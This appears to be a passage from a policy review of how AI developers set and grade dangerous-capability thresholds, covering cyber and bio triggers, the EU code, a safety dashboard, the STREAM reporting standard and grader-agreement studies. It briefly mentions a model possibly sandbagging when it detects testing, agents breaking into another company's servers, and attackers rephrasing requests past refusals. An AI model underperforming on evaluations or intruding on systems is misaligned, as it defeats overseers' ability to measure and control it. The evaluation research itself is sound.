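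Fifty attempts on The Last Ones give a good estimate of how often a model can take over that network, but the rate might be quite different for another company's network. After 20 or 30 runs, a tester would probably learn more by building a second and third network than by adding runs on the first.

### Why biology gets no common trigger

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too limited to set a trigger. All three companies' lower thresholds describe roughly the same thing, so the main obstacle is a lack of data for the formula rather than the wording. Cybercrime happens constantly and leaves records, whereas sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that their frequency, success rate and harm are all guesses.

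There is also no biological counterpart to The Last Ones. None of the biological tests examined is at once unsaturated, validated by others and able to cover an attack from beginning to end. The Virology Capabilities Test meets the first two criteria but covers only part of the process. Anthropic's uplift trials with experts cover more, but other researchers can't repeat them.

Those trials also show how noisy such evidence is. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and people with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just short of Anthropic's mark of 2. The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. With small samples and no published confidence intervals, both the rise and the fall could be due to chance. Opus 4.6 might also have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

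Anterola and colleagues instead describe a possible future trigger. Experts would estimate how much a model improves the chance of success at each stage of an attack. Many computer simulations would then combine these estimates to allow for uncertainty. The trigger would fire if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded some mark, such as a doubling of the overall chance of success, so about one simulation in ten exceeding the mark would be enough. This is far more cautious than their cyber rule, which requires an actual success.

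The trigger would count only improvements at the hardest stages, such as obtaining materials and delivering the weapon. The stated reason is that better planning makes little difference while those stages remain almost impossible. That is true of the absolute risk but not of the ratio the trigger uses. Suppose planning succeeds 40 per cent of the time and the other stages together succeed 1 per cent of the time, for an overall chance of 0.4 per cent. Raising planning to 80 per cent doubles the overall chance, and so does raising the other stages to 2 per cent. The hard stages matter more mainly because they have much more room to improve. A limit on the absolute increase in risk would capture this better than a ratio.

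They do make a good point about alternative routes. If a stage has two independent routes through it and each works 10 per cent of the time, someone who can try both has a 19 per cent chance of getting through. A model of the attack that includes only one route will underestimate the attack's chance of success by about half.

### A trigger for AI that speeds up AI research

The proposal goes furthest on AI that greatly accelerates AI research, which could make every other risk arrive sooner. All three companies have thresholds for this. Anthropic's requires progress at twice the normal rate, with automation as a plausible cause. OpenAI's requires five times the 2024 rate for "several months", and Google's requires a substantial acceleration.

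Anterola and colleagues show that the two numerical thresholds can be equivalent. A year at double speed produces one extra year of progress, and so do three months at five times the normal speed, which yield 15 months of progress. They propose the three-month version as the common trigger and measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

The test case is again Mythos Preview. Anthropic's best model scored 145 on the company's own version of the index in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 134 days later. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the rate of 16.4 between two earlier Anthropic models, so the trigger didn't fire.

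A factor of 2.7 is still above Anthropic's threshold of double the normal rate. If that pace continued for a little over seven months, it would produce an extra year's worth of progress, the amount that makes the two thresholds equivalent, but a trigger set at five times the normal rate would never fire. A rule based on accumulated extra progress would catch both a short burst and a longer, slower acceleration. It wouldn't show whether AI had caused the acceleration, which might come from more computing power or more staff.

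## Reducing many scores to one: a difficulty curve and a European dashboard

The proposed cyber trigger depends on one test, The Last Ones. But most dossiers contain many results, which somebody has to condense before comparing them with a threshold. The security company Irregular does this by drawing a curve for each capability, and a European research group does it by averaging test scores on a public dashboard.

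### From a curve to a capability level

Irregular's method starts with a set of tasks that test one capability, sorted by difficulty. The evaluator runs each task several times, because models perform inconsistently, and calculates the share of successful attempts at each difficulty level. These shares usually form a curve that falls from nearly 100 per cent on the easiest tasks to almost zero on the hardest. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate chosen beforehand, such as 10 per cent.

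The chosen success rate can decide which of two models looks more capable. Suppose two models attempt cyber tasks at seven levels of difficulty.

| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 95% | 85% | 60% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Model B | 90% | 70% | 45% | 30% | 20% | 12% | 5% |

If the evaluator joins the points with straight lines and uses a cut-off of 50 per cent, model A reaches level 4.2 and model B 2.8. With a cut-off of 10 per cent, model A reaches 4.9 and model B 6.3, so the order reverses.

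Which model is more dangerous depends on the attacker. Someone with a level 4 task and only one chance before the defenders notice would do better with model A. Someone who can keep trying would get more from model B, because 20 independent attempts at a level 6 task give a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. A developer should therefore choose the cut-off with a particular attacker in mind.

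The curve also doesn't show whether a model would solve more tasks if it tried again. Suppose level 6 has eight tasks, and a model always solves one of them and never solves the other seven. Its success rate is 12.5 per cent, the same as for a model that solves each task one time in eight, but repeated attempts would help only the second model. An evaluator can tell them apart by reporting the success rate for each task as well as for the level.

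A low cut-off also makes a model's level harder to measure. Given ten attempts at level 6, model B would fail all of them about 28 per cent of the time, and its measured level would then drop from 6.3 to 5.5.

### From capability levels to risk

Capability levels don't measure risk on their own, so Irregular compares them with a threat model, which lists the routes to an attack and the levels each route requires. An attack needs only one complete route.

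Suppose a route into a company's network requires level 4 in exploiting software flaws and level 4 in moving between machines. A model with levels 4 and 4 can complete it, but a model with levels 7 and 1 can't, even though both average 4. Irregular reduces each capability to one number but doesn't average different capabilities, so it avoids treating these two models as equal.

Irregular, whose legal name is Pattern Labs Tech Inc., says threat models should reflect each organisation's own priorities and calls "personalized, in-depth research" on them essential. This is sensible, since a bank and an AI developer face different attackers, but as a security company, Irregular also has a commercial interest in recommending research it could sell. If every developer uses its own threat models, outsiders will find it harder to compare the resulting risk levels.

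### What the European code asks for

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. The part that applies to the most advanced models is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
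- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

For each of these, a company must define measurable risk tiers that refer to what a model can do and may also take account of how it tends to behave. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company must also describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached.

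The company then estimates the probability and severity of harm and decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It may go ahead only if they all are. Its safety margin has to allow for poor elicitation, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that fail.

The Code leaves nearly all decisions about how to combine results to the company. An estimate can be a word such as "moderate", a position in a table of likelihood and impact, or a range of probabilities and costs in euros. The European Commission's text doesn't specify how many test results put a model in a tier, or how four separate risks combine into an overall one. One company could use a single trigger and another could average its tests, and both could comply if they justified their methods.

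Companies must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. They must also submit all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. An official who doubted a company's method could therefore combine the same results differently.

The Code does contain one fairly strict rule for combining scores. A company can skip some requirements, including outside testing, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the older one on each relevant benchmark, apart from negligible differences and small increases that don't materially raise the risk. A much lower score in chemistry therefore can't make up for a much higher one in cybersecurity.

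### A public dashboard for the same four risks

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that groups 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks. It covers 18 models and 1,188 test items. A higher score means a safer model, and grades run from F- to A+.

Most of these benchmarks measure whether a model agrees to do something harmful, not how well it could do it. Because the Code's tiers must refer to capabilities, the dashboard's scores alone can't put a model in a tier. Emmerson and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they don't present the dashboard as a measure of legal compliance.

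The pipeline first gives each model the published version of an item, but leaves that result out of the final score because the model may have seen the item in training. It then tries four variations, which paraphrase the request, switch between formal and casual language, frame the request differently, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, it puts the request into an invented workplace, with documents and earlier messages written by another AI model.

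Users can combine the results as an average or as a worst-case score. The average gives equal weight to the variations and the workplace scenarios. The worst-case score takes a model's lowest result on each item and averages those across items. Even a fairly safe model can do badly on this measure. If a model has an independent 90 per cent chance of refusing each of five versions of a request, it will refuse all five only 59 per cent of the time. Attackers can rephrase their requests, so the worst-case score is probably closer to what they would experience.

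Switching from the average to the worst case lowers the models' scores by 15 to 37 points. It can also separate models with similar averages. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 4 31B both average about 72, but their worst-case scores are 36 and 50.

### Checking the AI graders

A program can grade some of the answers. Two AI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each grade the rest using the benchmark's grading instructions. Emmerson and colleagues compared the models' grades with those of two people who graded a random sample blind. The table gives the kappas, with the number of responses in brackets.

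| Graders compared | CBRN | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Manipulation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude | 0.86 (1,884) | 0.76 (3,000) | 0.78 (550) | 0.84 (6,605) | 0.83 (12,039) |
| People and GPT | 0.84 (15) | 0.89 (25) | 1.00 (5) | 0.66 (50) | 0.78 (95) |
| People and Claude | 1.00 (5) | 0.84 (25) | 1.00 (4) | 0.71 (49) | 0.79 (83) |
| The two people | 0.84 (15) | 0.78 (25) | 1.00 (5) | 0.79 (50) | 0.82 (95) |

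Overall, the AI graders agreed with people almost as well as the people agreed with each other. But the perfect kappas come from only four or five responses each, and both AI graders did somewhat worse than the people on manipulation. Claude also refused to grade 12 of the sampled responses. The sample sizes show that ten of these were about CBRN, where a wrong grade could matter most.

The published kappas are broken down by risk but not by developer, so they can't show whether the graders favour models from their own companies. Anthropic and OpenAI, which made the graders, also have the two highest overall scores. Their models may refuse harmful requests more often, but comparing the graders' scores with human grades for each developer would be a useful check.

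In a second check, one person compared 96 rewritten requests with the originals and found that 83 per cent still tested the same harm. For manipulation the figure was 67 per cent. Some differences between a model's scores may therefore come from changes in the question.

### Changing the weight

Users can also choose how much a model's general capability counts against it. The formula is:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

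Here s is the safety score, c is the model's score on a general capability index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, and w is the weight. If w is 0, only the model's behaviour counts, and if w is 1, only its lack of capability counts. The idea is that harmful help from a more capable model is more useful to an attacker.

Emmerson and colleagues report that moving the slider can substantially change the order of the models. A small move is enough to reverse the order of two OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol has an average safety score of 83.7, and gpt-oss-120b has 83.5. Their capability scores are 47 and 12, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol vs gpt-oss-120b*. With no weight on capability, Sol is slightly ahead. With a weight of 0.1, Sol scores 80 and gpt-oss-120b scores 84.

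Those two were nearly tied, but a larger weight can also reverse a large gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro has an average safety score of 60.3, which is 23 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Artificial Analysis gives one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro a capability score of 36. If the dashboard tested the same version, DeepSeek V4 Pro would overtake GPT-5.6 Sol at a weight of about 0.64.

No test result can show which weight is right. The capability index is also a rough measure of danger, because it includes skills such as automating office work. A model that is unusually good at virology but average at everything else would get only a small penalty. Using a virology test for c in the CBRN category would make more sense.

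### What the average hides

In the published figures, each company's overall score is the plain average of its four risk scores. A company can therefore make up for ten points lost on CBRN with ten points gained on manipulation. In the worst-case view, xAI scores 59.6 overall and the Chinese developer Z.ai scores 59.3. But xAI's lowest category score is 41.4, compared with 48.1 for Z.ai, so ranking companies by their weakest category would put Z.ai ahead.

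An average can hide a danger within one category too. The CBRN score combines two benchmarks. HarmBench contains direct requests to carry out chemical or biological harm, while SOSBench asks for help specific enough to be of practical use. These are the worst-case scores for the six highest-scoring companies:

| Company | HarmBench | SOSBench | CBRN score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 94.4 | 77.0 | 85.7 | A- |
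| OpenAI | 96.2 | 68.6 | 82.4 | A- |
| xAI | 95.5 | 35.4 | 65.4 | B- |
| Z.ai | 95.3 | 30.3 | 62.8 | B- |
| Google | 97.2 | 24.6 | 60.9 | B- |
| Alibaba | 85.7 | 21.4 | 53.6 | C+ |

Google has the best HarmBench score of the nine companies on the dashboard but a very poor SOSBench score, and its B- doesn't reflect either result. HarmBench scores barely differ among the top five companies, but they raise all five averages. An attacker would simply use the requests that Google's models don't refuse.

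The dashboard also shows results from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the quiz on hazardous knowledge, but doesn't count them towards the grade. Anthropic's models correctly answered about 92 per cent of its questions in at least one version. So a company can get an A- because its models refuse to help, even though they have knowledge that an attacker might obtain by bypassing the safeguards.

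Another index from the same group, in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 70 out of 100, only six points below GPT-5.5. On the newer dashboard, it ranks third from the bottom of the 18 models. Both results could be accurate because the two indices use different tests, but the grades alone don't show this.

Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to try the dashboard. Twenty said they understood what the score represented, but only ten said they understood what it didn't represent.

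### Does a decision need one number?

Irregular accepts that reducing a curve to one level loses information, but argues that people often need a "decision-relevant number" for practical reasons. This is a fair point, because a company must eventually decide whether to release a model, and the Code requires it to judge the overall risk. If it has a long list of scores and no rule for using them, its executives will weigh them informally, and outsiders won't be able to check how.

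But a company can make a yes-or-no decision without averaging scores. It can report a profile, with a separate result for each danger, and set a trigger for each. If it required a worst-case score of at least 50 on both CBRN benchmarks, only Anthropic and OpenAI would pass, although five companies have a grade of B- or better. A profile also helps a company choose safeguards, since a filter for biology questions won't stop a cyberattack.

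*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study published by the Commission's research centre, proposes a "dual-trigger framework" that uses both capability triggers and safety benchmarks. Keeping the two separate would prevent a problem with the dashboard's formula, in which more frequent refusals can offset a higher capability score.

Experts also seem to prefer separate thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average was 1.22 for different risk thresholds for different harms and −0.67 for a single threshold for unacceptable risk. The experts were much less sure whether exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on release. The average for that question was 0, mainly because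 current estimates of risk are unreliable.

Setting a separate trigger for each capability can miss dangerous combinations. If the network attack described earlier requires level 4 in two capabilities, and both triggers are set at level 5, a model could carry out the attack without reaching either trigger. A developer can avoid this by setting a trigger for each route to harm, as Irregular's method does.

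The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, would go further and base tiers on expected harm where there is enough data. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes a table of likelihood and severity. As an illustration, it suggests that society might accept an 85 per cent chance of minor harm but not a 95 per cent chance, and a 1 per cent chance of serious harm but not a 5 per cent chance.

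A single limit on expected harm would give the same four answers only if the serious harm was between 17 and 95 times as bad as the minor one. If it was 1,000 times as bad, the accepted 1 per cent chance of serious harm would have over ten times the expected harm of the rejected 95 per cent chance of minor harm. A table like this can therefore be too lenient about rare disasters, so whoever draws one up should check it against expected harm.

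Caputo and colleagues think numerical tiers suit cybersecurity, where small incidents will probably give warning of larger ones. For risks that are harder to quantify, they recommend writing a set of harmful scenarios, with the full scenario as the highest tier and partial versions as lower ones. They would base tiers on capabilities alone only when neither approach works, partly because models often have "jagged" abilities, which tests can miss. A model with jagged abilities might fail at level 4 of Irregular's scale and succeed at level 6. Its curve could then cross 10 per cent more than once, and no single level would describe it.

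They also want governments and the public, not AI companies, to decide how much risk is acceptable. They recommend a safety buffer no matter who sets the tiers, with a larger buffer for greater measurement error and for more serious tiers. In the made-up cyber example, a test with ten attempts could rate model B almost a full level too low, so a developer worried about level 6 should set its trigger at about level 5.

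## What a second grader needs, and how far graders agree

An outsider who wants to check a developer's risk level must start with what the developer publishes. For most models this is a model report, also called a system card, which appears around release. One missing fact can stop the check, as happened when Anthropic did not publish the score range in its uplift trial for Claude Opus 4.

### What STREAM requires

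McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM, their reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, to give outsiders these facts. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What a second grader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which attacker and capability the test concerns, what scores would rule the capability in or out, and what a typical question looks like |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how well the graders agreed |
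| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version the developer tested, with which safeguards, prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Model performance | 3 | The main scores, their uncertainty, and results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well people did and under what conditions, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, how long the team had to consider it, and who disagreed |

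No single test has to meet all 28 criteria. For example, a multiple-choice test with a human baseline doesn't have to meet the six about graders or the two about missing baselines, which leaves 20.

A report earns 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, 0.5 for each it partially satisfies and 0 for each it doesn't satisfy. For partial credit, the report must include every fact on a minimum list, and for full credit, it must include most or all of a longer list. For a human baseline, the minimum is the number of participants and their qualifications. A developer that explains how it recruited its virologists but not how many there were scores 0 on that criterion.

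All the facts have to be in the model report. If the designers of a benchmark published a human baseline and the developer doesn't repeat it, the developer gets no credit for it. This rule matters because developers sometimes change a benchmark before they use it. For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, into an open-ended one. Human scores on the original were therefore from a different test than the one o3 took.

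McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion, so they don't use the total as a pass mark. They give half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts. Requiring every criterion is sensible, because a report with full marks on half the criteria and none on the rest has the same total as one with half marks throughout. If a report gets no marks on any of the elicitation criteria, a second grader can't interpret a model's low test score.

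One of the standard's invented examples shows how much elicitation can matter. A model averages 47.3 per cent on a test with the usual settings. With extra software around it, more computing and the best of five answers, it averages 63.7 per cent. In a related example, human experts average 62 per cent. A grader who saw only the first result would think the model well below expert level, while one who saw both would not. (The higher figure may still flatter the model's usefulness to a novice, who might not recognise the best of five answers.)

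STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could get full marks for a clear account of a useless test, though readers could then see that it was useless. This first version is also meant for benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues say it isn't sufficient for red-teaming or uplift trials, and they offer only preliminary advice on trials, based on interviews with people who have run them. Many interviewees thought that planning an attack on paper was a very doubtful substitute for a realistic one. A developer could therefore meet every criterion for its benchmarks and still not give a second grader enough information about the trial that mattered most to its decision.

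The standard is supposed to produce similar scores from different reviewers. To check the wording, five people scored two model reports using a draft of the standard, which McCaslin and colleagues then clarified. Two reports are too few to show how consistent reviewers would be across many developers.

### Why the date of a cut-off matters

Suppose novices score 60 per cent on a test, experts score 75 and a new model scores 68. The developer can say that the model did better than novices and needs more testing, or worse than experts and is no cause for concern. Both comparisons are accurate. If the developer chooses between them after seeing the score, and a launch depends on the answer, a reader has good reason to be suspicious. The reader has much less reason if the developer chose the novice comparison a month earlier and told someone outside the company.

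This is why STREAM requires a developer to report when it set its score ranges. The developer must also describe what evidence would have led to a different overall conclusion, and whether it had registered that interpretation in advance.

The model answer that McCaslin and colleagues provide is a complete combination rule. Their invented developer tells the British and American government institutes beforehand that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of these five conditions hold:

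- the model beats the average human expert on two or more chemical or biological benchmarks
- it raises novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points
- red-teamers get past its safeguards at least 40 per cent of the time
- internal testing shows a major increase in threat for four or more scenarios
- more than half of an expert panel thinks the model needs the next level of safeguards

Anyone with the results can check whether the developer followed this rule, and can also criticise the rule itself. For example, if a model raised novices' success by 60 percentage points, that result would meet only one condition, so the model could keep its lower risk level despite extremely worrying evidence. Without the written rule, nobody outside the company could have pointed this out before the test.

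A developer can get full credit for admitting that it registered nothing, because the criterion is about disclosure. It may also change a registered interpretation if it discloses the change. These allowances take account of Anthropic's objection that tests chosen in advance can miss new risks.

The criteria on time and disagreement also help a second grader. In another invented example, three of the eight people on a safety team object to the chosen level, and an outside panel then supports the majority by two to one. These details tell a reader that the case was close, which the published level alone would not show.

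### Hazardous details and opaque judgement

Developers have good reason to withhold some of this information. McCaslin and colleagues, who consulted biosecurity experts and people familiar with testing at the main AI companies, list details that could help an attacker, such as how to acquire a weapon, how to carry out critical steps, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. Disclosing the methods testers used to defeat a model's safeguards can be dangerous for the same reason.

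Under STREAM, a developer can leave such details out without losing credit if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in its report. The developer can also publish a sample question with parts blacked out. The standard's example hides the pathogen and the genes, but a reader can still see that the model must write a long laboratory protocol and explain how to check that it worked. The reader also learns that the question is close to average difficulty for the test.

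Ajeya Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that the AI industry can't develop safety standards while outsiders have to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in July. She writes about the risk that people lose control of AI and doesn't discuss tests for biological or cyber misuse.

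Cotra thinks lasting safety will probably require industry-wide technical standards. To write them, people need to know how large the risk is now, what each company does about it, and how well that works. But companies' current claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She therefore thinks outside investigators should spend less effort verifying those claims and more effort producing evidence, which they should publish as fully as possible.

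Publication would let companies copy each other's methods and find out whether those methods work. Companies find it hard to share such details privately, for social and legal reasons, and published reports are their main way of learning about each other's work. Publication would also let outside scientists help set standards. A catastrophe would harm these scientists like everyone else, but they have much less to gain from fast progress than the companies do. Finally, publication would expose evaluators who are careless or too friendly to the companies, because readers could check how they reached their conclusions.

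That last argument also applies to STREAM's third-party statements. If a government institute writes that a developer's elicitation was rigorous, readers are relying on the institute's judgement instead of the developer's, and they can't check either. The institute has less reason to be lenient, which matters a lot, but a standard-setter can't learn from its statement what rigorous elicitation involves.

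Full publication isn't a realistic alternative for biological weapons, and Cotra accepts limits even in her own field. METR published a methods appendix for the Hugging Face investigation but not its prompts or code, and readers still have to trust that evaluators aren't lying. A developer could reduce the problem by showing the hazardous material to two or three institutes separately and publishing how often they agreed. The details would stay secret, but readers would know whether the conclusion depended on which institute did the grading.

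### The same graders with a different dossier

Complete information lets a second grader assess the evidence, but the two graders may still disagree. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) measured agreement in a scheme that resembles the grading of a dossier, though it assesses how well developers have built an AI agent rather than dangerous capabilities. Its criteria include whether the developers have limited how long the agent can run and whether the agent waits for approval before it does something consequential.

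Judges rate 40 such features from 0 to 3. As in GRADE, the scheme records the strength of the evidence separately, from documentation alone up to independent testing. Fixed rules then turn the ratings into one of eight levels. Some of these rules are gates, minimum requirements that a high score elsewhere can't make up for. For example, an agent can't reach level 2 unless each of six safety features is rated at least 2 or doesn't apply to it.

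Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 publicly available agents. The judges were AI models, mostly copies of one Claude model, working in panels of three. They read a dossier of code and documentation that a program had compiled for each agent.

| | Same dossier, new panel | Changed dossier, new panel |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the ratings (alpha) | 0.887 | 0.812 |
| Agents given the same level | 27 of 30 | 11 of 22 |
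| Agreement on the level (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.09 |

The study of nine genetics laboratories used alpha, a statistic related to kappa. The dossiers in the right-hand column changed because Naik and colleagues had revised the program that collected them. The panels also changed, but the left-hand column shows that changing the panel alone made little difference.

Agreement on the ratings stayed high while agreement on the levels fell almost to chance because alpha was calculated only from features that both panels had rated. A judge who couldn't see the relevant file gave no rating, so the calculation left out the disagreement that mattered most. For the features used in the gates, kappa for whether a panel gave any rating was 0.81 with the same dossier and 0.29 with a changed one.

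The program could fit only 90,000 characters into each dossier. In all 22 cases where a panel couldn't rate a gate feature, the judges named material that was in the agent's published files but not in their dossier. One panel couldn't tell whether an agent's runs had a limit because the file with its main loop was missing.

A smaller experiment had a similar result. For nine agents, the program put files that seemed to contain safety features first in the dossiers. This changed 23 of 54 safety ratings, compared with 6 of 54 when a new panel read the unchanged dossiers. No agent's level changed, though, so a missing file affects the level only if the rating was near a gate.

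Two graders of a dangerous model could easily choose different levels because they had different evidence, even if they agreed about every test they had both seen. One might have read only the developer's report, while the other also had an outside evaluator's results or the full transcripts of an uplift trial. They should compare their lists of evidence before they argue about their judgement.

The rules also had a large effect. Thirteen of the 30 agents would have had a different level if the safety gate had required a rating of 1 instead of 2. Requiring evidence from code, not just documentation, for nearly all the gate features would have changed the level of 12. But when Naik and colleagues randomly varied the weights, the credit for each kind of evidence and the width of the scoring bands 2,000 times, no more than one agent's final level changed in any trial. The minimum requirements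 determined nearly everything, so people designing a similar scheme could spend months on weights that make little difference. That may not hold for other agents, because nobody had run these 30 for the assessment, and the rules capped any agent without evidence from a run at level 2.

The levels also depended on how the scheme treated missing evidence. An earlier rule ignored features that nobody could rate and put 26 agents at level 1 and four at level 2. Naik and colleagues changed the rule after seeing these results, and nine agents dropped to level 0, although the judges hadn't rated any basic feature as absent. Like a precautionary classification, the new level can reflect a lack of evidence. But the scheme also gives a range, such as "0 to 1", whose upper end is the level the agent might have reached if the missing features were ignored. An AI developer could similarly publish a range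 when its tests are inconclusive.

These figures probably overstate how well people would agree, because judges based on one model may share habits and make the same mistakes. The judges agreed much less on some features than on others, with an alpha of only 0.22 on whether an agent reports its failures. The people who ran the evaluation also designed the scheme, so an independent repeat would be useful.

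### Fixed rules still need someone to score the evidence

Some designers try to remove disagreement by making the rules completely mechanical. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes such a method for the security of AI software. The method doesn't grade dangerous capabilities either. A person inspects the software's files and scores 62 security controls from 0 to 3. A program then works out how feasible each known type of attack would be, also from 0 to 3.

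The program treats some protections as essential and others as optional. An attack gets the highest feasibility score, 3, if any essential protection is absent. It gets 0 only if every essential protection has the top score and every optional one scores at least 2. If a protection depends on several mandatory controls, its score can't be higher than the weakest control's score.

Huang and colleagues used software to check the rules for every possible set of scores. They showed that each set produces an answer on the scale, that the rules apply in the intended order, and that a stronger control never makes an attack look more feasible. A developer could run the same checks on a lookup table for dangerous capabilities, to make sure that every combination has a level and that more alarming evidence never lowers the level. Such checks can't show that the table assigns the right level to each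 combination.

They also can't make two people give the same scores. Suppose an attack has one essential protection, which depends on one control, and the optional protections are all strong. If one assessor gives the control a 2 and another gives it a 1, the feasibility is 1 for the first and 2 for the second, so the program keeps the full one-point difference in the result. A protection that depends on several mandatory controls gives assessors more chances to disagree, though some differences won't matter, because only the weakest control counts.

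Huang and colleagues argue that the scores depend on what is in the files, not on the assessor's discretion, because a written guide defines each score. Genetics laboratories also had written criteria but often disagreed about whether a variant met them. A detailed guide should help, but an experiment with several assessors is needed to test whether it is detailed enough.

### How much freedom to give a judge

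A grader can follow a rule exactly, adjust the rule's answer, or ignore the rule and make an overall judgement. Referees of wargames, in which military staff play out a conflict, have faced the same choice for about two centuries. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, compared these approaches using 378 actions from nine runs of an exercise about the Hugging Face attack. The judges decided whether these actions succeeded, not whether a model had a dangerous capability.

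Each player states the odds that its action will work, and a 20-sided die decides the result. The judge sets the number the roll must reach and can add a bonus or penalty to the roll. Epstein kept every roll the same, so any change in outcome came from the judging.

In one case, a player claims a 60 per cent chance and rolls a 10. The rulebook sets the target at 9 and adds 2 to the roll, so the action succeeds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can set its own target, chooses 12 and adds nothing, so the same roll fails.

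Epstein then had two AI judges rule on the actions again, to see how often they would contradict themselves.

| Method | Outcomes that changed when Claude Opus 5 judged again | Outcomes that changed when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged again |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | None, because there is no judge | None |
| Judge adjusts the rule's answer and gives reasons | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| Judge decides freely | 15.9% | 13.5% |

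When the two AI judges could decide freely, replacing one with the other changed 17.5 per cent of outcomes. Their own inconsistency would produce about 14.7 per cent even if they were equally strict and tended toward the same decisions. The remaining 3 points or so could be due to chance, given only nine games. Anyone who compares two graders therefore needs to know how often each would repeat its own decisions a few weeks later.

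Small inconsistencies can also add up in a dossier. If a level depends on ten judgements, and each has an independent 15 per cent chance of changing, the probability that at least one changes is about 80 per cent. If each has a 3 per cent chance, the probability falls to about 26 per cent. Under a single-trigger rule, one change could move a model to a different level.

Epstein also tried a panel of four AI models from different companies, with the median view deciding each outcome. The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The totals were still close, because the reversals mostly cancelled out: 271 actions succeeded under the rulebook and 279 under the panel. Similarly, two regulators could each put a fifth of all models in their highest risk level but choose largely different models, and comparing their totals wouldn't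 reveal the difference.

The panel didn't depend much on any one member. Dropping one changed 3.8 per cent of outcomes on average. Epstein ran the whole panel only once, so its consistency is unknown. The spread of the members' views didn't predict which rulings were fragile. That is disappointing, because an organisation might hope to use disagreement to find the cases that need another look.

Rulings can be consistent without being accurate, and Epstein doesn't claim to know which ones were right. The rulebook was perfectly consistent partly because it started from each player's own claim about its odds. It was also generous, since players claimed an average chance of 58.5 per cent and under the rulebook they received 74.3. A developer that sets its own threshold and applies it exactly can likewise be both consistent and lenient.

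The middle method looks the most promising for a dangerous-capability dossier. Graders would start from the level a rule produces and could change it if they wrote down why. They could still respond to something the rule's designers hadn't foreseen, and outsiders could see how often they departed from the rule and in which direction. Epstein's results support this only indirectly, since AI models judging a game may be more or less erratic than experts judging a weapons dossier.

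### An agreement study for dangerous capabilities

None of these studies shows how often qualified people would agree on a model's risk level. An experiment could measure this directly and would cost much less than a large uplift trial.

The researchers would first choose one threshold and specify the attacker, the amount of help that matters and the baseline. Cyberattacks would be easier to start with than biological weapons, because more of the evidence is safe to share. Graders with the right clearances could repeat the study for biological weapons later.

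About 30 dossiers would be reasonable for a first study. Some could come from real models, with the developers' names removed. Researchers could make the others by changing one detail in a real dossier, such as the size of an uplift trial, to see which changes affect the graders' decisions. About half the dossiers should be likely to get the higher level, because kappa would be very imprecise if nearly all of them described harmless models.

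With two graders, even a balanced set of dossiers gives only a rough estimate of agreement. If their true kappa is 0.6, the 95 per cent interval would run from roughly 0.31 to 0.89 with 30 dossiers, and from about 0.44 to 0.76 with 100. More graders are probably easier to find than more dossiers, so the study could recruit 40 people and divide them at random into four groups of ten.

| | Graders choose a level by overall judgement | Graders grade each result, and a fixed rule gives the level |
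|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model report | Group A | Group B |
| Full dossier, with everything STREAM requires | Group C | Group D |

If graders agreed much more within group C than within group A, poor reporting would be a large part of the problem. If they agreed more within B and D than within A and C, the fixed rule would be helping. The researchers could also apply several rules to the grades from B and D without asking anyone to grade again.

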